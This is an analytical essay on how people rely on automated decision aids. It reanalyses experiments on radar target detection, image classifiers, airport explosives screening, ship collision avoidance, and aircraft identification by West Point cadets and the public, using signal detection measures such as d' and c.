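Psychologists call the first strategy probability matching and the second maximising. Koehler and James (2009), in *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty*, had students guess the colours of marbles drawn from a bag in which about 75% were one colour, for 50 cents per correct guess. Of the 102 students in the analysis, 46 matched exactly and 14 maximised. Matching was no less common when students only had to say how many times they would guess each colour, which ruled out any attempt to follow a pattern. When the researchers described both strategies, 50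 students ranked maximising higher, including 18 of the 46 exact matchers, which suggests that many people match because maximising does not occur to them.

People also match when they respond to alarms. In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave 138 students a demanding main task while alarms went off, 25%, 50% or 75% of which were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, and about 10% responded in an all-or-none way. Matching is less clearly a mistake there, since responding to an alarm could take attention from the main task. In the radar experiments, answering "present" took no more effort than answering "absent".

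For someone with no information of their own, the loss from matching is greatest, at 12.5 percentage points, when the more common outcome has a probability of 75%. With advice that is right 93% of the time, as in the experiments with coloured dots, the loss would be about 6 points. Bartlett and McCarley included matching among their models of how people use such an aid, but treated it as an inefficient strategy.

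*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) gives a better definition of the ideal, in which the appropriate level of reliance is the one that maximises the expected payoff. On the radar task, a student who ignored the images, always answered "present" at 75% and "absent" at 25%, and guessed on the rest would have averaged 124 points per set of 96 trials, if each set started at 100. Matching without looking at the images would have averaged 112. The aided students averaged 127 on the clear images and 109 on the poor ones, where they would have done much better by using the messages alone.

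When students can see something, the best share of "present" answers also depends on d'. On clear images, Spain reports an average d' of 0.45 at 75% confidence, 0.64 at 50% and 0.79 at 25%. With these values and the study's scoring, the ideal student would have answered "present" on about 99%, 50% and 7% of the images. Spain's standard of 75%, 50% and 25% is therefore correct only at 50% confidence.

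### What the shift was worth

The best criterion at 75% confidence was therefore far more liberal than the one students used. With a d' of 0.45, the formula for c* gives −2.4, while the students averaged −0.54, or −0.66 in another of Spain's analyses. They had shifted too little, as people usually do. The expert label made them more liberal, which moved them closer to the best criterion.

In Spain and Bliss's data on poor images at 75% confidence, students with the expert aid raised about 0.8 more false alarms per 24 images than those with the novice aid, but also had about 1.7 more hits. They therefore got about one more answer right, which was worth two points. The underlying differences were only borderline significant, so the gain is uncertain, but there is no sign of a loss.

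At 50% confidence, a student who could not tell target images from target-free ones would be right half the time with any criterion. Students were close to this level on the poor images, so the expert group's extra false alarms barely lowered their scores, because extra hits made up for them. At 25%, such a student would do best by always answering "absent", so every additional "present" answer would lower the expected score.

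*Atomoxetine modulates the relationship between perceptual abilities and response bias*, a study of monkeys, plots the best criterion at each level of d' as a "line of optimal response" and measures how far each animal is from it. Whether a liberal shift is an improvement or a mistake depends on which side of the line the animal starts.

The next table applies this idea to Spain's experiment. Its estimates of c* and of changes in score are not from the dissertation. They assume that the label's average shift of 0.14 applied at every confidence level, with the novice group's criterion 0.07 above the average and the expert group's 0.07 below it. They are only approximate because they combine d' on clear images with criteria averaged over both kinds of image. The last two columns show the estimates if participants lost five points instead of one for each false alarm.

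| Displayed confidence | d' | Average c | c*, study's scoring | Change in score with expert label | c*, false alarm loses 5 | Change in score with expert label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.45 | −0.54 | −2.44 | +0.9 | 0.00 | −0.4 |
| 50% | 0.64 | −0.09 | 0.00 | −0.1 | 1.72 | −2.7 |
| 25% | 0.79 | 0.26 | 1.39 | −1.0 | 2.78 | −4.2 |

(The changes in score are in points per 24 images, compared with the novice label.)

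Under the study's scoring, the gain at 75% and the loss at 25% nearly cancel out, which would explain why Spain found that the label changed false alarms but not scores. The score may also have been too noisy to reveal a small difference.

The pattern agrees with a more general result from a model by Berger and colleagues, in which people who readily accept advice do better if the AI is more accurate than they are and worse if it is less accurate. If the message is read as a claim that a target is present, it was correct on 75% of the images at the highest confidence level, more often than the students were on their own. At the lowest level it was correct on only 25%, and the students would have done better to reject it.

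This doesn't mean the students reasoned well, because both aids' figures were equally accurate. The expert group's lean towards "present", whatever caused it, happened to help at 75%.

### When a false alarm costs more

The favourable verdict at the 75% base rate depends on the scoring. If a false alarm lost a student five points, it would leave them six points worse off than a correct rejection, while a hit would still be worth only two points more than a miss. The payoff ratio U would then be 3 instead of 1. The odds against a target at this base rate are one to three, so β* would be 1 and c* 0, whatever the student's d'.

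The students' average criterion of −0.54 would then be too liberal instead of too conservative, and the expert label would move them further from the best criterion. On clear images, this would lower scores by only 0.4 points per 24 images at 75% confidence, because scores change slowly near the best criterion. Scores would fall more at 50% and 25% confidence, where students should have become much more cautious.

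On poor images, the new penalty would change the result at 50% most. A student with a d' of 0 would have an even chance of gaining one point or losing five on each "present" answer, for an average loss of two, while "absent" answers would break even. In Spain and Bliss's experiment, the expert group gave about 2.9 more "present" answers at this level than the novice group. Those extra answers would lower the score by almost six points per 24 images.

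A heavier penalty for misses would have the opposite effect. If a miss lost five points and a false alarm lost one, c* would be 0 at 25% confidence, and the students' average of 0.26 would be too conservative. The extra false alarms would then be worthwhile even on images that probably contained no target.

Spain acknowledges that gaining and losing points is very different from a soldier's decision about whether an object is hostile, and suggests that the students may have answered as they did because errors had little consequence. The false alarms might have been mistakes in a real military operation, where reporting a friendly vehicle as an enemy could lead someone to fire on it. But the experiment cannot show that soldiers would make them, because the students had no more reason to avoid false alarms than misses.

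### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better experiment would use an aid that sometimes advises "present" and sometimes "absent", and would leave some trials without advice. Throughout the experiment, half of the images would contain a target, and operators would know this. The three main explanations of the label's effect would then predict different shifts in c.

| What the expert label does | c after "present" advice | c after "absent" advice | c without advice |
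|---|---|---|---|
| Makes operators readier to report targets in general | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Makes operators believe the aid is more accurate | Lower | Higher | No change |
| Makes operators copy the aid more often | Lower | Higher | No change |

The last two explanations predict effects in the same directions, but unequal payoffs could help distinguish them. An operator who uses the advice to set a cutoff should move that cutoff when the penalty for false alarms rises, while one who copies the aid without weighing the consequences would keep reporting whatever it flags. The experiment should therefore include one block in which false alarms carry the larger penalty and another in which misses do.

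The researchers should also vary the aid's accuracy independently of its label, so that both the "expert" and the "novice" are accurate for some operators and poor for others. Suppose the accurate aid has a hit rate of 0.9 and a false alarm rate of 0.1, the poor aid has rates of 0.6 and 0.4, and a false alarm loses five points. For an operator with a d' of 1, the best criterion after "present" advice is −1.10 with the accurate aid and 0.69 with the poor one. An expert label that moved operators' criterion from 0 to −0.5 would therefore improve their decisions with the accurate aid and worsen them with the poor one. Comparing the operators' scores would show whether the extra false alarms were worth raising.

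Such an experiment would need many more participants than the radar studies had. If the label's effect on c were as large as in Spain's dissertation, a simple comparison of two labels would need about 57 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Testing whether an effect of that size disappears when the aid is poor would need about 112 people in each of four groups, or about 450 in all.

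## Poor images when the aid carries no expertise label

Both radar experiments compared an aid labeled expert with one labeled novice. Neither included an unlabeled aid, so their results can't separate the effect of a poor image from the effect of the label. If noise alone makes operators follow any aid more closely, the label explains only part of the expert group's shift on poor images. If noise instead makes them follow aids less, the label's effect was larger than the shift.

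*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) gives good reasons to expect people to depend on an aid either more or less when a problem is hard. People feel they need help with hard problems, so they should depend on the aid more, sometimes even when they would do better alone. But aids also tend to make more errors on hard problems, and people who notice those errors should trust and depend on the aid less.

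Poor images can make operators need more help and also doubt the aid more, so whether they should follow it depends on whether it is more accurate than they are. Suppose an operator working alone is right on 90% of clear images and 60% of poor ones, and must either follow the aid or ignore it. If the aid is right on 80% of both kinds, the operator should ignore it on clear images and follow it on poor ones. If noise lowers the aid's accuracy on poor images to 55%, the operator should ignore it on those too. Operators rarely know these figures, so they have to guess how much the noise hurts the aid, and the formal prediction about labels depended on the same guess.

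Doubt about the aid may also affect ratings more than behaviour. In a second result that Pharmer and colleagues report from Patton and Wickens's review, varying an aid's reliability affected trust more than twice as much as it affected dependence. A poor image could therefore lower trust noticeably while people kept following the aid, much as Spain's students did.

### Benefiting from advice and following it

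In a 2003 experiment by Maltz and Shinar, people used cues to search for targets in images. Cueing helped them on hard images and hurt them on easy ones. The same result would appear if they depended on the cues equally on hard and easy images, so it doesn't show that they depended on them more when the images were hard.

Suppose people copy a cue on 30% of trials, whatever the image looks like, and the cue is right 75% of the time. On hard images, where they would be right 60% of the time without the cue, copying raises their accuracy to 64.5%. On easy images, where they would be right 95% of the time, it lowers accuracy to 89%. The effects differ only because the cue is more accurate than the person on hard images and less accurate on easy ones.

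The harm on easy images suggests that people failed to ignore cues they didn't need, so an aid can evidently have too much influence even without an expertise label. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* cites Maltz and Shinar for the related point that people may keep depending on a diagnostic aid after its reliability has fallen below about 75%, even if they would do better without it.

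An experiment on finding letters comes closer to measuring dependence itself. Schwark and colleagues found in 2010 that people were more likely to accept an automated aid's advice on harder trials, according to *Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier* (Ingram, Moreton and colleagues, 2021). People may have relied on the aid more because they needed more help. They could also have been less able to tell when the advice was wrong, and so accepted errors they would have rejected on an easier trial. To separate these explanations, researchers need to count how often people accept correct advice and wrong advice on each kind of image.

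### What blur does to people's judgment of the aid

Ingram and colleagues showed each of 74 participants, mostly university students, 160 photographs of animals, vehicles, food and household objects, with labels from AlexNet, a neural network that classifies images. Participants rated how accurate each label was and how much they trusted the classifier, then kept the label or replaced it with their own. The researchers cropped half of the photographs and blurred them on the participants' screens. They selected the photographs so that the classifier was right on half of the clear ones and half of the unclear ones, making its accuracy independent of image quality.

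| Photograph and label | Trust in the classifier | Judged accuracy of the label | Labels kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, correct label | 72% | 92% | 87% |
| Unclear, correct label | 51% | 59% | 60% |
| Unclear, wrong label | 36% | 34% | 31% |
| Clear, wrong label | 24% | 10% | 7% |

Overall, participants kept 47% of the classifier's labels on clear photographs and 46% on unclear ones, which is not a significant difference. When the photographs were unclear, they replaced more of the correct labels but fewer of the wrong ones. Ingram and colleagues' statement that people were more likely to replace the classifier's labels on difficult trials is therefore true only of the correct labels.

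Berger and colleagues apply the formulas for d' and c to advice, and doing the same here makes the pattern clearer. Blur made people much worse at telling correct labels from wrong ones, with d', calculated from the group averages, falling from about 2.6 on clear photographs to 0.7 on unclear ones. It barely changed how willing they were to accept the labels, as the criterion c went only from 0.19 to 0.11.

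A poor image might still make people depend more on a better classifier. This one was wrong half the time, so participants who couldn't see what was in a photograph had little reason to rely on it. The comparison between correct and wrong labels is also slightly unfair for unclear photographs, because participants found the correctly labelled ones more familiar (41% against 30%) before they saw any label.

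Average trust fell from 48% on clear photographs to 44% on unclear ones, but the larger change was that people's ratings moved towards the middle. Ingram and colleagues summarise a 2013 experiment by Merritt and colleagues that found something similar with an automated baggage scanner. Trust was highest when the scanner was obviously good, lowest when it was obviously bad, and in between when cluttered bags made its performance hard to judge. So people trust a good aid less, and a bad aid more, when the images are unclear.

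Ingram and colleagues also used a six-item questionnaire to measure people's general tendency to trust machines. They expected this tendency to matter more when the photograph was unclear. Its correlations with trust were 0.12 and 0.14 on unclear photographs, compared with 0.06 and 0.09 on clear ones.

I would not rely much on this pattern. Each participant used four versions of the display, and the reported p-values make sense only if the analysis counted each participant four times, as though there had been nearly 300 people. If it had counted each of the 74 participants once, none of these correlations would be significant. The participants' behaviour doesn't show the expected pattern either. People who trusted machines more kept more of the correct labels, on both clear and unclear photographs, but did not keep more of the wrong ones.

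### Errors on easy images

Operators usually see a mixture of clear and poor images, and what they learn about an aid from one kind can affect how they respond to its advice on the other. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson tested this in 2006 with a target detection task. In their first experiment, the aid missed targets on easy trials for some participants and on difficult trials for others. Those who saw it miss easy targets trusted it less and disagreed with it more on difficult trials.

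Participants were wrong to reject the aid's advice on difficult trials. All of its misses came on easy trials, so its advice was most useful on the difficult ones. Participants performed worse overall than people whose aid failed only on difficult trials.

A second experiment also varied the type of error. The aid either missed targets or reported ones that were not there, on difficult trials alone or on both difficult and easy ones. Errors on easy trials were again the harmful ones, and both types of error had similar effects.

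In both experiments, participants who saw easy errors were also more willing to answer "present". This makes sense when the aid misses targets, because disagreeing with "absent" advice means answering "present". It is harder to explain when the aid reports targets that aren't there, because people who distrust "present" advice should be less willing to answer "present". A general loss of trust therefore can't fully explain the result.

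The participants' reasoning would have been sensible about a person, since someone who overlooks an obvious tank will probably overlook a hidden one too. But software can fail for reasons that have little to do with what people find difficult, so an error on an easy image may be much weaker evidence of how it will perform on a hard one. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson suggest giving operators specific information about an aid's limitations. This information would probably help operators more than being told that the aid is an expert.

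### Explosives alarms in packed bags

Professional airport security screeners face the same problem. Some airports let passengers leave laptops and other electronics in their bags, which speeds up the queue but makes the X-ray image harder to read. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, tested how this affects screeners who work with an automated explosives detector.

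The researchers recruited 100 screeners from an international airport and analysed data from 98. Each screener judged 384 images, of which 48 contained a gun, a knife or a bomb built into an electronic device. One group saw the devices in separate trays and had no aid. The other two groups had the aid, and saw the devices either in separate trays or inside packed bags. The aid drew a red frame around anything that might be an explosive. In both aided groups, it flagged 12 of the 16 bombs and 34 harmless images. The researchers told screeners its rates of correct and wrong alarms and gave them feedback during 56 practice trials, but not in the main test.

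Screeners acted on 58% of the correct alarms when the devices were in trays and 46% when they were in bags. When the aid missed a bomb, screeners also missed it 60% of the time with trays and 82% with bags. Huegli and colleagues therefore conclude that difficulty lowered compliance and raised reliance. They attribute the lower compliance to a "cry-wolf" effect, in which frequent wrong alarms lead people to ignore correct ones. Only 12 of the 46 alarms in the study were correct.

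Packed bags may have made screeners less willing to report anything, whatever the aid did. This explanation is simpler than the alternative, since it would be odd if packed bags made screeners trust the aid less when it gave an alarm and more when it gave no alarm.

| "Present" answers | Devices in trays | Devices in bags |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs, aid gives an alarm | 58% | 46% |
| Bombs, no alarm | 40% | 18% |
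| Harmless images, aid gives an alarm | 13% | 8% |
| Harmless images, no alarm | 9% | 3% |

Every figure is lower for bags than for trays. But when the aid gave an alarm, the rate of "present" answers was 28 percentage points higher for bombs in bags and only 18 points higher for bombs in trays. If dependence means how much the advice changes the answer, the screeners seem to have depended on the aid more when the image was harder to read, even though they ignored more of its alarms.

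The criterion c, calculated from these averages, seems to follow the same pattern. When the devices were in trays, c was 0.46 after an alarm and 0.80 without one. When they were in bags, it was 0.75 and 1.40, so the gap nearly doubled. The estimates of d' hardly differed between trays and bags, which suggests that packed bags made screeners more reluctant to report a target but not much worse at recognising one.

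These calculations are rough. The four bombs the aid missed may also have been harder for people to see, and some of the "present" answers to harmless images were probably reports of suspected guns or knives. Huegli and colleagues did not test whether the effect of an alarm differed between trays and bags. Still, their figures for compliance alone don't show that difficulty weakened the aid's influence.

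Together, the figures imply that screeners found about 54% of the bombs in trays and 39% of those in bags. The aid alone would have found 75% of both. Huegli and colleagues recommend sending every flagged bag to a manual search instead of letting screeners overrule the alarm on screen, which seems sensible when a missed bomb is so much worse than a search.

They also conclude that the aid improved bomb detection only when the bombs were in trays. The experiment can't show that the benefit was limited to trays, because the unaided group never saw bombs in bags. Screeners with the aid found fewer bombs in bags than in trays, but they might have found even fewer without it.

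Trust ratings don't help explain these results. Among the 59 screeners who rated the aid, trust did not correlate significantly with compliance (r = −0.11) or reliance (r = 0.14).

### When the aid really does get worse

The classifier and the explosives detector were as accurate on hard images as on easy ones. Pharmer and colleagues instead made their aid less accurate on hard problems, reasoning that real aids usually make more errors on the problems people find hard. Their participants steered a ship to avoid a collision, using a moving display instead of a noisy picture. In the second experiment, 56 psychology students each worked through 40 scenarios online with an aid called Caskade, which advised them to turn left, turn right or stay on course. A scenario was hard when turning left or right would leave the ships about equally far apart, which made the safer direction difficult to judge.

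| Problems needing a turn | Advice that was correct | Advice that students followed |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (9) | 100% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 73% | 73% |
| Hard (12) | 59% | 64% |

Pharmer and colleagues had predicted that students would follow the aid more on hard problems. They attribute the opposite result to a loss of trust. In their account, students learned from the score they received after every trial that the aid often failed on hard problems, so they stopped following it there.

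The experiment doesn't test the part of this explanation that concerns trust. Students rated their trust only once, at the end, so we can't tell whether they trusted the aid less on hard problems. Students who trusted the aid more did follow it more, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.67 in the two groups, but these are correlations across students and don't show whether trust changed from problem to problem.

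Part of the fall in compliance also occurred because hard problems came with more wrong advice. Students could tell correct advice from wrong advice to some extent, following correct advice about 75% of the time and wrong advice about 57% of the time. If they had followed each at those rates on every problem, compliance would still have fallen from 75% on easy problems to about 68% on hard ones, roughly half of the fall that Pharmer and colleagues observed. When the researchers looked at correct advice alone, compliance did not differ significantly between easy and medium problems.

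The students could also rely on a navigation rule they had learned, which generally favours turning right and passing behind the other ship. They followed advice to turn right 82% of the time but advice to turn left only 70%. The argument from need assumes that people facing a hard problem have only the aid to rely on. That is true of a student who has just glimpsed a noisy radar image, but not of one who can always follow the rule and turn right.

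Half of the students also saw the aid's confidence in its advice, which was lower on harder problems. Seeing it made no detectable difference to compliance, which was 75% with the display and 72% without it. The displayed confidence ranged only from 65% to 80%, a much narrower range than in the radar experiments, so students may have had little reason to treat one piece of advice differently from another.

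### Which effect wins

| | Ingram and colleagues | Huegli and colleagues | Pharmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid's accuracy on hard cases | Same as on easy ones | Same as on easy ones | Much lower |
| Feedback | None described | In practice only | After every trial |
| Advice followed on hard cases | About as often | Alarms less often, "no alarm" more often | Less often |

Operators' need for help should outweigh their doubts about the aid when poor image quality affects them but not the aid. An image may be blurred on the screen but not in the file that the software reads, and a detector may use information that a person can't see. Doubt is more appropriate if the aid works from the same degraded image. But operators can act only on what they believe about how poor images affect the aid, and none of the three studies reports whether participants thought it was impaired as much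 as they were.

How easily people can see an aid's errors affects its influence separately from how many errors it makes. Huegli and colleagues note that Spain's operators reported noticing the aid's errors better when image quality was good. On poor images, then, an aid can become less accurate without losing influence, as long as nobody tells the operator the right answer. Errors on clear images are easy to see, and Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson found that they can make people distrust the aid on hard images where it is performing well.

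Feedback removes much of this protection, because the operator learns about errors that the poor image would have hidden. But if the aid is as accurate on poor images as on clear ones, feedback should gradually show that too, and operators who know how badly they do alone should then follow the aid more.

By these standards, the radar task strongly favoured depending on the aid when images were poor, because noise did not make the aid's confidence figures less accurate and the feedback hardly ever exposed a clear error. Students with any aid should therefore have followed it more closely on poor images. Those with the expert aid did, but those with the novice aid showed no significant change.

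The novice label may therefore have held back an increase that poor images normally produce, rather than the expert label creating one. Students might have inferred from the descriptions that the state-of-the-art system could cope with the noise in a poor image and that the one with ineffective algorithms couldn't. If so, they should rate the two aids as similarly accurate on clear images but very different in accuracy on poor ones.

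## Aircraft identification by the public and by military cadets

Students in the radar experiments could only guess, from a general description, whether their aid could cope with a poor image. Participants in two larger studies read a description that said how far their adviser had got with testing on the task "under these conditions". Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a fully tested adviser as for one still in testing, but the description made little difference among the public.

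### The task and the description

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They practised on five unobscured pictures with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then completed ten timed rounds, of which the first five were easier. They had 10 or 7 seconds for each picture, and some features were partly or fully hidden. In the hardest pictures, one of the three features was completely hidden, and participants could not verify the answer from what remained.

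After the participant answered, a message from a supposed team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, identified the aircraft as friendly or enemy. One sentence in the message described the adviser as either having "undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions" or still being tested and trained to do so. Participants saw a reminder of their first answer and then kept it or changed it. In about one round in nine, they were told that the team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

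Both papers call these descriptions "high confidence" and "low confidence", terms that are easy to misread. Unlike Spain's aid, the adviser never gave a probability. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) misread the terms, reporting that cadets looked at "the tool's own confidence indicators". The descriptions varied in how competent they made the adviser sound, so they closely resemble expertise labels. But they refer to a testing record rather than prestige, and "still being tested" is a fair reason to doubt an adviser's accuracy, as is the word "ineffective" in Spain's novice text.

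The experimenters randomised whether the advice was right, regardless of how the adviser was described, so tested and untested advisers were each right about half the time. With only two possible answers, that is no better than guessing. Participants had little chance of finding this out, because the papers describe feedback only for the practice rounds.

The design improves on the radar experiments in two ways. Each person was given both descriptions, mixed from round to round, so their responses under the two can be compared, although this also makes the contrast hard to miss. People also answered before they saw the advice, so a change of answer cannot be a coincidence in the way that agreement with an aid can. However, people who have just committed to an answer may be reluctant to give it up.

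### How often people changed their answers

Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 members of the original public sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answer at a rate of 0.085 with a tested adviser and 0.046 with one still in testing. For the matched public group, the rates were 0.117 and 0.114.

These figures do not fit the paper's own descriptive tables, which put the overall rate at 0.14 for cadets and 0.23 for the public. Each overall rate is higher than both of the rates it should average. The lower figures are probably shares of all rounds with advice, whichever description the adviser had. If so, each group's two rates should add up to its overall rate. The public's do, at 0.231, and the cadets' come close, at 0.131, though the paper does not explain the difference. Since each description appeared in about half of the advised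 rounds, the actual rates would be about twice the printed ones.

| Answers changed | Cadets, tested adviser | Cadets, adviser in testing | Public, tested adviser | Public, adviser in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 8.5% | 4.6% | 11.7% | 11.4% |
| Share of rounds with that description | 17% | 9% | 23% | 23% |
| Share of rounds in which the adviser disagreed, at most | 34% | 18% | 47% | 46% |

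The last row assumes that people change only answers the adviser contradicts, since they have no reason to change one the adviser confirms. Random advice contradicts about half of all first answers, however good the participant is, so this assumption doubles the rates again. On all of these scales, the ratio between the rates for the two descriptions is the same, and cadets responded to the description far more than the matched public did.

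In the full sample of 9,000, people changed 23% of their answers. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that the "tested" description raised this rate by 1.7 percentage points for an AI adviser and 1.6 points for a human one, with a standard error of 0.4 in each case. The effect is therefore well established but very small, about one extra change for every sixty pieces of advice. Spain's label raised "present" answers by six points, but it was much longer, and students read it once and then worked with a single aid for an hour.

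Young, educated members of the public may still respond to such descriptions. Their gap was about 0.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.5 to 2.7, and the effect in the full sample is well within that range.

Kahn and colleagues also do not report a direct test of whether the description affected cadets more than the public. They found a significant effect in one group and a non-significant one in the other, which does not by itself show that the effects differ. They probably do differ, though. The effect was about 7 points larger among cadets, with an interval of roughly 4 to 11, when calculated from the doubled rates with every round treated as independent.

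Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made no significant difference to cadets or to the matched public. In the full sample, people changed their answers most often when advised by a tested human, but when the adviser was still in testing, they followed the AI more than the human.

Horowitz and Kahn also measured general attitudes to AI by asking whether people agreed with seven statements such as "Artificial intelligence is exciting". Among people with below-median trust in AI, the description of the AI made little difference. Those above the median changed their answers noticeably more often when the AI was described as tested. This suggests that a good testing record mainly influences people who are already open to the technology. Openness to AI can't explain the cadets' behaviour, because their average trust score was almost the same as the matched public's (0.61 and 0.59). Neither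 study asked people how much they trusted the particular adviser, so neither shows how the description affected trust in the sense used for the radar aid.

Difficulty had a larger effect than how the adviser was described. In the full sample, people changed their answers 3.5 points more often in the harder rounds when the adviser was an AI and 4.1 points more often when it was a human. This is consistent with people relying more on advice when they can see less, but the harder rounds always came last, so tiredness or familiarity with the task may have contributed.

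Neither paper reports whether the description mattered more in the harder rounds. With 9,000 people making ten decisions each, the data would give a far more precise answer than the radar experiments could. I would expect the description to matter more in those rounds, because an adviser trained "under these conditions" should have its greatest advantage when the conditions are bad.

### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

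Kahn and colleagues counted errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, where the picture contained enough information to check that advice. They defined automation bias as changing an answer to follow wrong advice, and algorithm aversion as not following correct advice. By their count, the public showed automation bias in 9.0% of rounds and cadets in 3.9%, while algorithm aversion was almost equal between the groups, at 45.1% and 44.4%.

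Both pairs of figures need correcting. The percentages are calculated from 1,592 rounds for the public and 516 for cadets, which is about how many easier rounds gave each group any AI advice, right or wrong. Only about half of those rounds gave wrong advice, so the public followed wrong advice in about 18% of the rounds that gave it, and cadets in about 8%. The paper's regression, which is limited to wrong advice, gives 18.2% and 8.3%.

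With the same correction, the aversion figures come to about 90% of all right advice, which can't be the rate at which participants refused it. Many participants must have given the right answer before the AI confirmed it, and when they rightly kept that answer, they were counted as rejecting the advice. This counting rule largely explains the paper's finding that aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups.

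A fairer measure would include only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant. Kahn and colleagues do not report how often participants' first answers were right in the main task, but the practice scores (52% for the public and 77% for cadets) allow a rough estimate.

| | Matched public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as printed | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong advice, share of all wrong advice | 18% | 8% |
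| Followed wrong advice that contradicted a right answer (estimate) | 35% | 10% |
| "Rejected" right advice, as printed | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| "Rejected" right advice, share of all right advice | 90% | 89% |
| Rejected right advice that contradicted a wrong answer (estimate) | 80% | 51% |

If these estimates are even roughly right, cadets were better than the public at both using right advice and resisting wrong advice, which the nearly equal rates of 45% and 44% do not show. The last figure for cadets is uncertain because it is based on about 59 rounds. If time pressure lowered the accuracy of their first answers to 65%, that figure would be 68%.

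Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' sensitivity to testing history as a sign of well-calibrated trust. That sensitivity was reasonable given what the cadets knew, because a system that has passed extensive tests is usually more reliable than one that hasn't. But in this experiment the tested adviser was no more accurate. When it contradicted a cadet, it was right only if the cadet was wrong, which would be 23% of the time based on the practice scores. The cadets' eight extra changes per 100 pieces of advice from tested advisers would then have left them with about four fewer right answers, or a smaller loss if they mostly changed answers they were unsure of. They would have scored better if the description had affected them as little as it did the public, and they had still rarely changed their answers.

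### What the experiment can show about false alarms

If "enemy" is the target, calling a friendly aircraft an enemy is a false alarm. The published error rates do not separate false alarms from misses. Someone who follows wrong advice may change a correct "friendly" to "enemy", which is a false alarm, or a correct "enemy" to "friendly", which is a miss. Both count equally as automation bias.

The number of answers people change is a poor measure of their readiness to report an enemy. Suppose people at first call 70% of enemy aircraft and 30% of friendly ones "enemy", then change 40% of the answers that the adviser contradicts. Their final number of false alarms depends on which advice they follow.

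| "Enemy" advice followed | "Friendly" advice followed | Contradicted answers changed | Final false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 40% | 48% |
| 40% | 40% | 40% | 38% |
| 20% | 60% | 40% | 28% |

The overall false-alarm rate could also hide much of the description's effect, as in the earlier example of an aid that advises both "present" and "absent". This is because fewer false alarms after "friendly" advice would partly offset the extra ones after "enemy" advice.

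The individual answers could settle the question if they were divided by the aircraft's true identity, the advice and the description. In some ways they would be better evidence than the radar data. The advice was sometimes "enemy" and sometimes "friendly", so compliance and reliance could be measured separately. People's first answers also show their criteria before they saw the advice and its description, so researchers could distinguish a response to the advice from a general readiness to report enemies.

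Such an analysis would still not show whether accepting extra false alarms was a mistake. Neither paper mentions a reward for right answers or a penalty for wrong ones, such as mistaking a friend for an enemy, so there is no best criterion to compare the participants' criteria with. The cadets earned a small course bonus for completing the survey, however well they did.

### Why cadets responded to the description

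Kahn and colleagues favour training as the explanation but say they cannot prove it. West Point teaches all its cadets about military technology and AI, and its theme for the 2024–25 academic year was "The Human and the Machine". Cadets scored 0.53 on a short test of AI knowledge, compared with 0.27 for the matched public. Someone who has learned why systems need testing might well pay more attention to whether a system has been tested.

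The study compared cadets with civilians rather than trained cadets with untrained ones, so it did not measure the effect claimed in Defense One's headline, that West Pointers "can be trained" to evaluate AI better. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the military average. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited completed the survey, and those who did may have been more conscientious than the rest. The cadets all attended an American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries.

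The evidence that AI knowledge itself makes a difference is weak. In Kahn and colleagues' regression, being a cadet predicted a lower chance of following wrong advice, but a person's background in AI did not. Horowitz and Kahn earlier found that people with a moderate background in AI changed their answers most, and Kahn and colleagues argue that cadets are further along this curve, towards appropriate use. But in Horowitz and Kahn's regression, the peak is at about 0.42 on the index of AI background, and the cadets' average was 0.41 (or about 0.39 with Horowitz and Kahn's index weights, which differ from those in the later paper). On that curve, cadets should have changed their answers slightly more often than the matched public, whose average was 0.25. However, Horowitz and Kahn's raw averages start to fall earlier, from about 0.31, so their results don't clearly predict whether cadets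 should change their answers more or less often than the public.

A newer experiment also suggests that people with a military background do not all respond to AI in the same way. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system, especially if many civilians might be harmed. More detailed information removed the difference. The participants were 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026). West Point cadets, by contrast, treated human and AI advisers almost alike. However, approving a strike carries moral weight that naming an aircraft in a survey does not, and the Israeli experiment did not vary the system's testing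 history.

Skill at the task is at least as good an explanation as training. Accuracy of 52% in practice is barely better than chance, even though the pictures were clear and there was no time limit. The standard deviation of scores among the matched public was 0.25, close to the 0.22 expected if everyone had guessed on all five practice pictures. Most of these people seem not to have learned the task, while the cadets, who scored 77%, mostly seem to have learned it.

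In Horowitz and Kahn's public sample, where military training was not a factor, whether an AI was described as tested mattered more to people who were better at the task. Those with perfect practice scores changed their answers about 20% of the time for a tested AI and 16% for one still in testing, while those with low scores changed theirs about equally often for both. The description of human analysts also mattered more to skilled participants, who followed a tested analyst as often as everyone else did, about 24% of the time, but followed one still in testing less. People who know what they saw have to weigh it against the advice, so the adviser's record is relevant, whereas people who are guessing may change answers almost at random.

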